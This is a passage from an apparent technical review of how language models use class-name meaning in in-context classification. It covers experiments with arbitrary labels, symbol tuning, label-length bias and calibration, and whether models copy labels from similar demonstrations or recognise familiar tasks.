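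Marinescu and colleagues had proposed that the two influences are largely independent. If $\tau(y)$ is the label that stands for class $y$, $x$ is the query and $D_\tau$ is the set of demonstrations with those labels, their hypothesis is

$$p(\tau(y) \mid x, D_\tau) \propto q(\tau(y) \mid x, D_\tau)\, p(\tau(y) \mid x)$$

The factor $p$ is the label prior, and $q$ is what the model learns from the demonstrations. The researchers assume that $q$ is about the same for all labels. The stable ranking fits this assumption well, but the flat curves fit it less well. If the demonstrations contributed the same evidence for every label set, they should also have improved performance on the sets near chance, which had the most room to improve. The researchers themselves report that the speed of learning depends on both the labels and model size.

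The weak label sets may have been harder for a model to use than meaningless labels, though. The algorithm picked "cloudy" because it happened to suit a few sentences, but the word has its own associations, which a model would have to overcome before it could use the word as a label for an emotion. "Foo" would interfere less, so these curves may understate what a model can do with neutral symbols.

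The study still offers another reading of Pan and colleagues' results. They had taken the poor ABSTRACT scores of small models as a sign that such models cannot learn a new mapping. Marinescu and colleagues argue that arbitrary labels simply start much lower, and that small models learn too slowly to make up the difference in a short prompt. On the three-class task, even their smallest model improved with more demonstrations. If this reading is right, low arbitrary-label accuracy in a small model shows slow learning and not necessarily an absence of it. (The comparison of sizes is not perfectly clean, since each model had its own label sets and the 70-billion model was an instruction-tuned version.)

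### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions. It could raise or lower arbitrary-label accuracy. The training prompts often contain demonstrations, which might teach a model to use the examples it is given, but they also have meaningful class names, which might teach it to rely on the names.

Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM and found that instruction tuning improved classification when "foo" and "bar" replaced the class names, with the largest gain in the smallest model. Averaged over six datasets, Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by 9.6 points and came close to PaLM-62B, a model almost eight times its size. The effect varied widely by dataset, with Flan-PaLM-8B scoring 28 points higher than PaLM-8B on SST-2 but 23 points lower on SUBJ.

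With one demonstration per class, Flan-PaLM scored close to 0% on most datasets. Guessing between "foo" and "bar" would have scored about 50%. Wei and colleagues suspect that the model was instead answering with words outside the set of labels. The problem disappeared with two or more demonstrations per class.

Using the permitted labels is a separate skill from matching them to the right texts, and plain models seem to learn to use the labels easily. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters on prompts containing eight descriptions of animals, labelled with five nonsense words in no meaningful pattern. When asked about a dog, the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on the nonsense words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Even small models, then, take their answers from the labels they see. Their difficulty in the foo/bar test is more likely to be in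 matching labels to texts.

Instruction tuning also made PaLM less likely to follow reversed labels. From this, Wei and colleagues concluded that tuning strengthens both the model's ability to learn label mappings from the examples and its reliance on what the label names already mean, but that it strengthens this reliance more.

### Training on arbitrary labels

Ordinary instruction tuning may let a model succeed by reading the class names. One remedy is to remove the names during training, as Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) did with Flan-PaLM in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They built training prompts from 22 public classification datasets, removed the instructions, and replaced the class names with symbols drawn from about 30,000 integers, letter combinations and words. Each prompt had 2 to 10 demonstrations per class. Because the symbols changed from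 prompt to prompt, a model could not memorise their meanings and had to infer them from the demonstrations.

They tested the models on 11 other datasets, with 4 demonstrations per class and symbols that had not appeared in training. The table gives average accuracy in percent. Random guessing would score 42.4.

| Model | Real names, with instructions | Real names, no instructions | Arbitrary labels, with instructions | Arbitrary labels, no instructions |
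|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM-8B | 63.9 | 61.6 | 42.4 | 44.2 |
| After symbol tuning | 57.6 | 54.3 | 58.2 | 52.8 |
| Flan-PaLM-62B | 74.3 | 70.0 | 57.0 | 50.5 |
| After symbol tuning | 75.5 | 70.8 | 71.4 | 60.3 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 82.2 | 77.4 | 70.7 | 58.1 |
| After symbol tuning | 84.4 | 78.8 | 80.0 | 63.6 |

Symbol tuning raised arbitrary-label accuracy at every model size, by 5.5 to 15.8 points. With arbitrary labels, the tuned 8-billion-parameter model slightly outscored the untuned 62-billion one, and the tuned 62-billion model outscored the untuned 540-billion one. A short period of training therefore helped about as much as making the model eight or nine times larger. Most of the change came within the first 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, and 1,000 steps took about 16 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model. This speed suggests that the training mostly draws out an ability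 the models already had, although the experiment doesn't test this directly.

Despite this gain, the smallest model's accuracy with real class names fell by 6.3 points with instructions and 7.3 without, possibly because it had overfitted to the symbols and lost some of its use of prior knowledge. The larger models improved slightly with real names. The variety of the training data also mattered, since tuning on only one or two datasets could raise accuracy with arbitrary labels while lowering it with real names.

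Without instructions, the tuned 540-billion-parameter model scored 63.6 with arbitrary labels, 15 points lower than with real class names. Adding an instruction that described the task raised the arbitrary-label score to 80.0, slightly above the score for real names without instructions. Much of the benefit of real names apparently came from the information they gave about the task, which an instruction could also provide.

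On reversed labels, symbol tuning improved accuracy by 26.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and by about 34 for the other two in the table. In this test the researchers also reversed the answer key, so a higher score means the model followed the demonstrations more often. The untuned models started so far below chance that these gains raised the average only to about chance. On a few datasets, including SUBJ, the tuned models followed the reversed labels much more often than not. Learning to treat unfamiliar symbols as labels only partly helped the models use familiar words with the wrong meaning.

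Other training methods keep the labels and change the demonstrations. *Concept-aware Data Construction Improves In-context Learning of Language Models* (Štefánik, Kadlčík and Sojka, 2024) proposes training prompts in which every demonstration shares a pattern of reasoning with the query. From the candidate demonstrations, the method picks those that leave the model least likely to answer correctly. Much like symbol tuning, it aims to create training examples in which the demonstrations are worth using.

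### Changes during pretraining

One comparison in the symbol-tuning study isolates the effect of more pretraining text fairly well. The researchers tested the standard Flan-PaLM-62B and a version whose pretraining had continued from 780 billion to 1.3 trillion tokens. Before symbol tuning, the extra text raised accuracy with real names and instructions from 74.3% to 77.3%. With arbitrary labels it made almost no difference (57.0% against 56.3% with instructions, and 50.5% against 51.0% without). In this single pair of models, tested with 4 demonstrations per class, more pretraining seems to have strengthened prior knowledge but not the ability to learn label mappings from the examples.

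Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, followed the two abilities through pretraining. They measured accuracy with shuffled and with arbitrary labels on 16 datasets, using copies of each model saved at 16 points in training, plus the final version. They counted an interval between copies as "competition" if one accuracy rose and the other fell, both by more than one percentage point. All the models showed some competition, and a few showed it in more than half of the intervals.

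Wang and colleagues also measured the intensity of the competition by dividing the size of the fall by the size of the rise. In Pythia, a family of models that differ in size but share a training procedure, average intensity dropped sharply as size increased from 410 million to 12 billion weights, except at 1 billion. They suggest that a larger model has room for both abilities. Models with less intense competition also tended to do better on ordinary prompts at the end of training (correlation −0.59).

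"Competition" may be too strong a word. Two scores that fluctuated independently would also move in opposite directions in up to half of the intervals, so opposite movements are weak evidence that one ability grows at the expense of the other. The results do show that arbitrary-label accuracy can fall as well as rise during pretraining, so a finished model's score depends partly on when its training stopped.

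### Which models the evidence covers

The model sizes needed to pass these tests in 2023 do not apply to newer models. PaLM-8B and the small GPT-3 models often struggled with arbitrary labels, but Gao and Gao found in 2026 that plain models with 3 to 4 billion weights could sort sentences using labels such as "foo" and "bar" after at most twelve demonstrations. Their tasks were simple, such as telling animals from food or English from Spanish, which explains part of the difference. However, Monea and colleagues found that small models from 2024 also kept most of their accuracy when long prompts used numbered labels for dozens of intents.

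The very large models with published arbitrary-label results include PaLM-540B, OpenAI's models from 2022 and earlier, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested Gemini on financial sentiment with the labels "A", "B" and "C". The other experiments since 2023 described here used models of at most 70 billion weights, and many used none above 8 billion. No arbitrary-label tests appear to have been published for the frontier models of 2026, or for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A reasoning model could state the rule ("foo marks the pleasant stays") and then apply it, whereas the models in these experiments had to give the label immediately. Results from one kind of model may therefore not apply to the other.

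The closest evidence comes from a different kind of task. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tests whether models can use meanings that exist only in the prompt. Many frontier reasoning models did much better than models with public weights, especially when the items to be learned lay along a single line, but none solved the task completely.

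## Can the drop in accuracy be read as reliance on label meaning?

If accuracy falls from 84% to 78% when numbers replace the class names, we can't conclude that the meaning of the names contributed 6 points. Names and demonstrations often carry the same information, so a model without one can use the other. Renaming the classes also changes things other than meaning, such as the number of tokens in each label, which alone can raise or lower accuracy.

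### Why the drop is not a share

Take an invented task with two classes of equal size, and suppose that a model scores as follows.

| | Correct mapping in the demonstrations | No usable mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Real names | 84% | 80% |
| Arbitrary labels | 78% | 50% |

The model reaches 80% accuracy from the names alone, 78% from the demonstrations alone, and 84% with both. Removing the names therefore lowers accuracy by 6 points, and removing the mapping lowers it by 4.

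Guessing gives 50%, so the full prompt gains 34 points over chance. The names alone produce 30 of these points, and the demonstrations alone produce 28. For most queries either source is enough, so accuracy drops by only 6 points without the names and 4 without the demonstrations. These drops don't measure each source's share of the gain, since together they would leave 24 of the 34 points unexplained.

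A researcher who runs all four prompts can measure this overlap as an interaction:

$$A_{\text{both}} - A_{\text{names}} - A_{\text{demonstrations}} + A_{\text{neither}} = 84 - 80 - 78 + 50 = -24$$

A negative value means the sources overlap. A positive value means each source adds more when the other is present, which could happen if the names identify the task and the demonstrations show where the boundary between classes lies. Suppose each source alone gave 60% accuracy and both together gave 90%. Removing either would lower accuracy by 30 points, and the two drops would add up to 60 points, although the whole gain over chance was only 40.

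The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, can still divide the total between the two sources by averaging what each adds when it comes first and when it comes second. In the table's example, the names get (30 + 6)/2 = 18 of the 34 points and the demonstrations get (28 + 4)/2 = 16. But splitting the overlap equally is a convention, and nothing in the model corresponds to it.

The drop in accuracy can also be smaller than the share of answers that change. Accuracy falls by 6 points if 6% of the queries go from right to wrong, but also if 16% go from right to wrong and 10% go the other way. In the second case, changing the names changes at least 26% of the answers. Comparing the answers to each query under the two prompts would show how many changed.

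### What accuracy cannot register

Accuracy depends on which label the model gives the highest probability, but not on how large that label's lead is. The margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of its rival, measures the lead. Suppose that for one query the class names and the demonstrations each add 2 to the margin. With only two candidate labels, a margin of 4 gives the correct label a probability of 98%. Without the names, the margin is 2 and the probability is 88%. The model has lost half the evidence for the correct label, but its answer is still correct, so accuracy doesn't change.

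When a model does well with either kind of label, a ceiling effect limits the drop in accuracy to the few queries whose margin was already small. It can make sense to divide the margin itself into a part from the label names and a part from the demonstrations, provided that the two contributions are additive.

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) shows that accuracy can miss a lot. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, with every number of demonstrations from zero up to the most that fit in the prompt. This took little compute because a model predicts every token in its prompt from the tokens before it. One pass over a prompt with 50 demonstrations therefore also gives the model's prediction for each demonstration's label, given only the earlier demonstrations.

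On SST-2, the film-review dataset, the accuracy of the Falcon models soon levelled off, while the probability they gave to the correct label kept improving. When the researchers gave the demonstrations random labels, only one of the four Falcon models, the plain 40-billion-parameter version, lost much accuracy. But with the longest prompts, random labels lowered the average log-probability of the correct label in all four models, by 0.13 to 0.34. Someone looking only at accuracy would have concluded that three of the models barely used the mapping between reviews and labels in the demonstrations.

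A drop of zero is also uninformative if the model was only guessing with the real class names, because it can't be expected to do worse when numbers replace them. For this reason, Kossen and colleagues disregard every combination of model and task in which ordinary demonstrations did not significantly beat guessing, and an obfuscation test needs the same rule. Many of the combinations they disregard are smaller models on tasks that compare two sentences.

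The log-probability of "Class 7" is not comparable with that of "refund request" because the labels differ in length and in how common they are. The difference in log-probability between two labels of the same kind is a safer measure, because anything that affects both labels equally cancels out.

### Classes missing from the prompt

When there are dozens of classes, a short prompt may show only some of them, as in the retrieval system of Milios and colleagues. A model can still guess the real name of a class it has not been shown. If a customer writes that they want to stop a payment, "cancel transfer" is a natural answer even if no demonstration has that label. But if that label is replaced with "Class 17", no model could work out the answer, because nothing in the prompt connects the number to cancelled transfers.

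Suppose that the prompt shows the correct class for 90% of queries, and that the model gets 85% of those right with either kind of label. For the other 10%, it recovers the correct class 40% of the time when it can use real names, and never when it has numbers. Its accuracy is then

$$0.90 \times 0.85 + 0.10 \times 0.40 = 80.5\%$$

with real names, and

$$0.90 \times 0.85 = 76.5\%$$

with numbered labels. The names do contribute 4 points here, but only for classes that the prompt left out. For every class with a demonstration, the model does equally well without them. If $s$ is the share of queries whose class appears in the prompt and $g$ is the share of the rest that the model guesses by name, the drop from this cause is $(1-s)g$.

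How often the prompt included the correct class in the 2023 experiments has to be partly estimated. On HWU64, the voice-assistant dataset, copying the label of the closest request gave the right answer for 75.5% of queries, so the correct class must have been in the prompt at least that often. The retriever was much weaker on GoEmotions, the dataset of Reddit comments. For comments labelled "neutral", that class was among the five most frequent in the retrieved examples only 18% of the time, which is no better than picking five of the 28 classes at random.

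It is therefore reasonable to ask what random retrieval would do on GoEmotions. The pool has 10 comments for each of 28 classes, so a prompt with $M$ comments drawn at random misses the query's class with probability

$$\binom{270}{M} \Big/ \binom{280}{M}$$

This is about 47% for 20 comments and about 5% for 70. Missing classes could therefore explain much of the loss on GoEmotions with short prompts, but little of it with full prompts, where real names still gave higher accuracy.

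The simplest control is to put at least one demonstration of every class in the prompt. Where that is impossible, researchers can report accuracy separately for queries whose class was shown and queries whose class was not. The long prompts in the later experiment by Monea and colleagues came close to showing every class, and numbered labels still lowered accuracy on the intent datasets, so missing classes are not the only reason for the drop.

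### Do models answer with labels they have not seen?

The calculation assumes that a model will sometimes name a class that appears in none of the demonstrations. The fixation study by Liu suggests that models may rarely do this. It tested six plain models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families on four tasks with two one-word labels each: dog or cat, positive or negative, hot or cold, and big or small. Each prompt had eight demonstrations.

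In the main test, all eight demonstrations had the same label, such as "cat", and the query described a dog. Accuracy on these queries was between 0% and 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the demonstrations were split equally between the two labels. The effect was strongest when all eight labels were the same. Qwen3-8B got 42% of queries right with seven "cat" labels and one "dog" label, but 0% with eight "cat" labels.

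Liu concludes that models treat the labels in the demonstrations as the complete list of possible answers. The test with five nonsense words supports this most directly, since the word "dog" received almost no probability. But even in that test, between a third and just over half of the probability went to words outside the list, so the list was not strictly complete.

A further test addresses missing classes more directly. Three models classified descriptions of dogs as dog, cat, bird or fish. The demonstrations either included all four labels or left out "dog".

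| Model | Probability of "dog" when shown | Probability of "dog" when left out | Accuracy when left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 33% | 4% | 1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 56% | 35% | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 41% | 46% |

Leaving a label out of the examples made all three models less likely to use it, but only Pythia-1B behaved as if the demonstrated labels were the only ones allowed. The other two gave the correct unseen name almost half the time, close to the 40% in the hypothetical calculation. Labels such as "cat", "bird" and "fish" make "dog" an obvious further option, while a set of nonsense words doesn't suggest what the missing label might be. Real names can therefore help with missing classes, though less than they would if the choice of demonstrated labels had no effect on the model's answers.

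The test sets were small, with 10 items per class in the two-class tasks and 20 items per condition in the four-class test. Liu repeated the runs with 10 to 20 random seeds, but in the two-class tests the seeds mainly reordered the same eight demonstrations, so they add less information than new items would. Four of the six models scored only 51% to 60% on the animal task when the labels were balanced, little better than guessing. For those models, the fall to near 0% shows a strong pull towards the demonstrated label more than the breakdown of a working classifier. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and Liu leaves open whether models of 70 billion or more would behave the same way.

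### Arbitrary labels are not neutral

An arbitrary label can keep some meaning. For example, "0" suggests "negative", so always assigning "0" to negative reviews makes the test too easy, and the drop in accuracy then understates the effect of removing label meaning. The opposite assignment makes the test too hard, so the drop overstates that effect. Pan and colleagues addressed this by drawing a new random assignment for every prompt, so that such associations help about as often as they hurt.

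With only two labels, running both assignments and comparing the results is simpler. Kossen and colleagues did this with "A" and "B" on sentiment, hate speech and pairs of medical questions, using one large model per task. The models learned both assignments about equally well, which is good evidence that these letters had no strong link to either class. A study that reports only one fixed assignment lacks this evidence.

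Labels can also be associated with each other. Programmers use "foo" and "bar" as a pair of placeholder names, so one in the prompt may make a model more likely to predict the other. *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (2026), which studies how models classify images from examples in the prompt, found this in a test with one example per class. After an example labelled "Bar", the model gave some probability to "Foo" as the next label, although "Foo" had not yet appeared. Changing the labels to "Rud" and "Baz" removed this bias and improved performance. Randomly reassigning the original labels to the classes would not have helped, because the two words remain associated whichever class gets which word.

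Using several unrelated sets of labels controls for this problem. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, used ordinary nouns such as "river", "stone" and "cloud", and report that changing which noun stood for which class made no significant difference. However, their prompts stated the substitution outright, for example by telling the model to output "river" for world news. A small bias matters less when the model does not have to infer the mapping, so the choice of noun might matter more in a prompt with only demonstrations.

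If accuracy differs between sets of meaningless labels, the loss of meaning can't explain the whole drop. Pan and colleagues found lower accuracy with symbols than with numbers or letters, even though all three removed the meaning of the class names, so the extra drop with symbols must have another cause.

### Label length, frequency and calibration

To score a class name of several tokens, a program usually multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it:

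$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid x, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

Each additional token multiplies a label's score by a number below one, so longer labels tend to score lower. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, call this label length bias. Suppose a one-token label has a probability of 0.20, and a three-token label has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. The longer label scores 0.18, below the shorter one, even though each of its tokens was quite likely.

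Taking the geometric mean of a label's token probabilities corrects for its length, but favors labels whose later words are easy to predict from the earlier ones. Once a model has written "Business &", "Finance" is almost certain, which raises the average for the whole label. The researchers found that Llama 3.1 8B then chose "Business & Finance" too often on a dataset of questions sorted by topic.

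Their remedy adds calibration as a second step. They replace the query with a content-free input, such as "N/A" or an empty string, and record the probability of each label. Then they divide each label's score for the real query by this baseline. If a label gets a high probability regardless of the text, its baseline is high, and the division removes that advantage.

The scoring method can affect the score more than the choice of label does. The table shows macro-F1 scores, in percent, for Llama 3.1 8B with real class names and five demonstrations. The free-output method uses retrieved demonstrations, and the others use random ones.

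| Scoring method | AG News (4 classes) | BANKING77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 83.8 | 37.8 | 55.9 |
| Corrected for length | 85.3 | 36.3 | 64.1 |
| Corrected for length, then calibrated | 78.0 | 59.5 | 73.1 |
| Free output, matched to the nearest label | 80.4 | 47.5 | 52.3 |

On BANKING77, correcting for length and calibrating added almost 22 points with the class names unchanged. That is more than twice the largest loss that Monea and colleagues measured on intent datasets when they replaced names with numbers. The benefit shrank with more demonstrations, and on AG News, where the prompt already showed every class, calibration lowered the score. Still, the comparison shows that a drop in accuracy attributed to lost meaning can come from a change in label length.

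Numbered labels are more uniform than real names, so they remove some length bias and could even raise accuracy for that reason. But they can introduce a bias of their own. Some tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, split numbers into single digits, and the one for the first LLaMA models is an example. "Class 1" is then the beginning of "Class 12", and

$$P(\text{Class 12}) = P(\text{Class 1}) \times P(2 \mid \text{Class 1}) \leq P(\text{Class 1})$$

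If a program scores each label by multiplying its token probabilities and stops at the last digit, "Class 12" can never score higher than "Class 1", whatever the query. Either also scoring the line break after the label or writing "01" instead of "1" would fix this. One-token labels avoid the problem. Liu checked that each of the five nonsense words was a single token for every model family in the study.

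A model may favour label words that were common in pretraining, as it might favour "good" over "atrocious" for reasons unrelated to the review. It may also favour labels that are frequent in the prompt or close to the query. When Wu and colleagues grouped the demonstrations by class, their model flagged far more harmless posts if the "illicit" examples came last. In Liu's main test, one correct demonstration placed just before the query raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same demonstration at the start of the prompt had no effect.

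These preferences can hide what a model has learned. Suppose the demonstrations add 1 to the margin of the correct label, but the model favours "0" over "1" by 1.5 for every text. The margin is then 2.5 when "0" is correct and −0.5 when "1" is correct. If the classes are equally common, accuracy is 50%, although the model has learned something from every prompt. Randomly assigning the labels to the classes would spread the errors evenly over the classes without reducing their number. Calibration would subtract the 1.5 and raise accuracy to 100%.

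Calibration has to measure the baseline with the demonstrations still in the prompt. Without them, the probability of "foo" after "N/A" is almost zero, and dividing by such a small number inflates the score for "foo". Liu observed that this type of correction worsened fixation on nonsense labels. Ordinary calibration raised Pythia-1B's accuracy on the animal task from 0% to 60%, but did not remove all fixation. Wynn and colleagues needed calibration to get stable accuracy.

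Changing the order of the demonstrations can change the score, so a small drop may not reflect reliance on label meaning. When Wu and colleagues shuffled the demonstrations in their two-class task, the standard deviation of the F1 score was about 3 points with four demonstrations, 5 points with eight, and less than 1 point with 64. A 5-point drop measured with eight demonstrations in a single order could therefore come from the order alone.

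### Matching free output to a label

Milios and colleagues matched each freely written answer to the closest valid label, a step that works differently for real names and numbers. If the model writes "card not delivered", a program that compares meanings can match it to `card_arrival`. Because that program is also a language model, it may use the meaning of the names to correct an answer that was not quite valid. Numbered labels have no such meaning to compare. "Class 1" and "Class 12" are nearly the same text but stand for unrelated classes, so an incomplete or malformed number could be matched to any class with a similar number.

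The matching program therefore helps real names but not numbered labels, which makes the drop look larger than it should. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue more generally that errors by a matching program can distort the evaluation of the language model. The effect on the 2023 results was probably small, because few outputs needed matching.

To control for errors in matching outputs to labels, researchers can let the model choose only among valid labels, either by comparing their probabilities or by blocking every other output. Monea and colleagues blocked other outputs and still found a drop in accuracy on the intent datasets, so matching cannot be the only cause either. Researchers who have to use free output can count only exact matches and report how many answers were invalid under each kind of label.

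### Meaningful names differ among themselves

The drop is measured from the model's accuracy with the real class names, but those names are only one choice among many. A dataset on opinions might call its classes "support" and "oppose", "for" and "against", or "pro" and "con", and a model may do much better with one pair than with another.

Li, Zhao and Scarton (2025), in *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-Shot Classification*, measured this on nine datasets for stance classification, which is deciding what position a text takes on a claim or topic. They collected single-word synonyms for the class names, removed unsuitable ones by hand, and gave each set to three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts listed the options but contained no examples. The table shows scores between 0 and 1 for one dataset per model, chosen from those with large differences.

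| Model | Dataset | Worst names | Original names | Best names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | emergent | 0.387 | 0.467 | 0.740 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ibmcs | 0.300 | 0.759 | 0.898 |
| Flan-T5-xl | semeval | 0.166 | 0.467 | 0.706 |

The scores for the best and worst names differed by more than 0.1 for every model on every dataset, and the original names never gave the best score. Some sets of names scored badly because the model chose the same name for nearly every input. With the options "support", "deny" and "neither", Flan-T5 tended to answer "support" to everything on the semeval dataset. More detailed names, such as "agree with the claim" instead of "agree", made little difference on average.

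Without demonstrations, a model can identify the classes only from their names, so these differences are probably near their largest. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Separability-Driven Samples and Multiple Class-Related Words Selection for Advancing In-Context Learning*, found smaller differences in prompts with one demonstration per class. They noticed that "bad" separated positive from negative film reviews more clearly than the official name "negative", so they labelled each demonstration with several related words, chosen using the model's outputs. Average accuracy over seven datasets rose from 79.3% to 81.2–81.6% for LLaMA-2-7B and from 53.4% to 60.3–60.8% for the older and smaller GPT2-xl, depending on how they read the answer.

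The drop in accuracy after obfuscation depends on the original class names. If those names suit the model badly, replacing them lowers accuracy only slightly, and the model seems less dependent on meaning than it would with better names. Repeating the test with several sets of synonyms as the original names, and several sets of arbitrary labels as replacements, would show how much of the drop is due to a particular choice of words. Training can also change how much this choice matters. In *SALSA* (2025), the choice of labels for an entailment task had a large effect on accuracy before fine-tuning and very little afterwards.

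An average over classes can hide such effects. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested different names for the ways Reddit users respond to misinformation. With names written for environmental topics, Llama-3-70B reached an F1 score of 0.68 on responses that check facts, but only 0.09 on responses that express belief in the false claim. New names can shift answers from one class to another, so an obfuscation test should report results for each class as well as the average.

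Some datasets have official class names that are already close to arbitrary, because organisations often sort texts by internal codes and abbreviations. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) lists codes that do not convey their meaning among the reasons why a model without task-specific training falls short of the methods in published papers. *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (2026) reports that training with several wordings for each label helps with unfamiliar words but not with abbreviations or codes. Replacing "QX-14" with "Class 14" removes almost no meaning. A drop near zero would then reflect the dataset's labels, and the same model might still depend heavily on names like "refund request" in other datasets.

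## If accuracy survives, has the model learned the task from the demonstrations?

When accuracy stays high with arbitrary labels, the demonstrations must have told the model something, because nothing else in the prompt links "foo" to any kind of text. But the model may have learned very little from them. It can reach the right label in three ways:

- It learns a new distinction, one it could not make before it read the prompt.
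- It copies the label of whichever demonstration most resembles the query.
- It recognises a distinction familiar from pretraining and learns only which label stands for which class.

In the hotel reviews, a model could answer "foo" for "The bed was wonderfully soft" by copying the label of "The room was spotless" or by recognising praise. The query "The room was filthy" would distinguish the two, because its wording is still closest to "The room was spotless". Copying would therefore give "foo", while recognising the criticism would give "bar". Neither method requires the model to learn a new distinction. For that, the labels would have to follow something like a private rule of the hotel's, which matches no concept the model already has.

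Pan and colleagues concede that this kind of recognition is possible, and Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) object to the test for this reason in *ICL Ciphers*. The texts are still readable when the labels are arbitrary, so a model can still work out from them which familiar task it is facing.

### What remains to learn when the classes are familiar

Recognition has a simple mathematical form. According to Pan and colleagues, Xie and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a model acquires concepts in pretraining and treats demonstrations as evidence about which concept applies. Here a concept $c$ is a way of sorting texts into classes. If $D$ is the set of demonstrations and $x$ the query, then

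$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_c p(c \mid D)\, p(y \mid x, c)$$

The first factor is the probability of the concept given the demonstrations. The second is the probability of label $y$ for this query if that concept is correct.

To see what renaming does, separate each class $k$ from its label. Let $\phi$ be the code that assigns labels to classes, so that $y = \phi(k)$. Replacing "positive" with "foo" changes $\phi$, but it leaves $p(k \mid x, c)$ alone, which is the model's ability to tell a pleasant review from an unpleasant one. With real names, the model knows the code before it reads a single demonstration. With arbitrary labels, it has to infer the code together with the concept:

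$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_c \sum_\phi p(c, \phi \mid D)\, p(\phi^{-1}(y) \mid x, c)$$

Suppose a model initially assigns probabilities to only two concepts for the hotel reviews, 95% to sentiment and 5% to whether the text contains the word "was". The four demonstrations fit both concepts perfectly, so these probabilities don't change. The demonstrations determine only the code, in which "foo" means praise under the first concept and "contains 'was'" under the second. For the query "The lift was broken", the model then gives "bar" a probability of 95%. The higher probability of sentiment comes entirely from pretraining.

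Real names also help identify the concept, so renaming the classes can lower accuracy through $p(c \mid D)$ even when the model can still tell them apart as well as before. This fits Kossen and colleagues' finding that models learn arbitrary labels more slowly than the original ones.

The code itself can be very small. With $N$ known classes and $N$ labels there are $N!$ possible codes, so picking out the right one takes $\log_2(N!)$ bits. For two classes that is 1 bit. For the 64 intents of HWU64 it is

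$$\log_2(64!) \approx 296 \text{ bits}$$

or fewer than five bits per class. A model that could identify the class of every demonstration would need just 63 of them, one for each class but the last. To answer one query it needs even less, because it only has to know the number of a single class, which is at most $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits.

The bit count assumes that the model already knows the boundaries between classes, which real names help to show. If a question about a car has the label "Class 12", the class could be "entity" or the narrower "entity vehicle". The number of bits also predicts the loss of accuracy poorly. In the results of Monea and colleagues, Llama lost 15 points on TREC-fine, which needs 214 bits, but less than 6 points on CLINC150, which needs 873. It lost nothing on TREC, which needs 9.5.

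### How strong is the pull to copy?

Models copy labels from similar demonstrations. *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) tested this on product reviews by putting the query itself among the demonstrations, sometimes with the correct label and sometimes with the wrong one. GPT-J (6 billion weights) repeated the attached label 90.8% of the time when it was correct and 73.9% of the time when it was wrong. The figures for GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights) were 94.2% and 81.7%.

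A simple model turns these figures into a rate of copying. Suppose GPT-J copies the attached label with probability $q$ and otherwise answers by itself with accuracy $a$. With two possible labels,

$$q + (1-q)a = 0.908$$

$$q + (1-q)(1-a) = 0.739$$

Adding the equations gives $1 + q = 1.647$, so GPT-J copied about 65% of the time. The implied accuracy of its other answers is 74%, close to the 73% it scored on this dataset with no demonstrations. The same calculation gives a copying rate of 76% for GPT-NeoX.

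An exact duplicate of the query is an extreme case, but ordinary near neighbours had a similar effect. Lyu and colleagues found that random labels did little harm when the demonstrations were chosen at random, but much more when they were the training texts closest to the query. The labels in these experiments were meaningful words such as "great" and "terrible". "Foo" and "bar" have no prior association with the query that could counteract the copied label, so the effect might be even stronger with them.

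### Does copying explain the losses on HWU64 and GoEmotions?

A nearest-neighbour classifier does not use the meaning of labels, so renaming the classes cannot change its score. Its score therefore shows how well a model could do after obfuscation just by copying labels from similar examples. In the study by Milios and colleagues, it reached about 75% accuracy on HWU64 but a macro-F1 of only about 11 on GoEmotions without the neutral class. If the language models fell back on copying when the class names were obfuscated, their scores should have dropped moderately on HWU64 and sharply on GoEmotions, which is the pattern in the charts.

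This match is only suggestive because it rests on two datasets that differ in many ways besides how well copying works. The two baseline scores also use different metrics, and the GoEmotions baseline is an F1 score, while the chart of losses on that dataset shows accuracy.

Recognition predicts the same pattern. Requests to a voice assistant are easy to tell apart, so a model can see from one demonstration that "Class 41" is about the weather. In GoEmotions, a model can't tell from a comment such as "I really relate to this" whether the comment's number stands for approval or realization, so it would struggle to work out the code even if it never copied anything.

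Milios and colleagues removed the close matches in their resampling test but kept the real names, so the test could not separate the two accounts. Using numbered labels in the same test could separate them, because a model that copies would lose much more accuracy than one that recognises the classes. The quality of the matches also matters, at least with real names. When they retrieved demonstrations by shared words instead of by meaning, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-7B fell from 87.8% to 84.8% on HWU64 and from 89.5% to 84.9% on BANKING77.

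Bertsch and colleagues tested this in 2024 by restricting how much the model could relate the demonstrations to each other. According to *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024), their results suggest that long prompts help mainly because the model can retrieve similar examples, and much less because it comes to understand the task. The same paper adds that the comparison may be biased because the restricted version had access to more demonstrations.

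### Do language models answer like nearest-neighbour classifiers?

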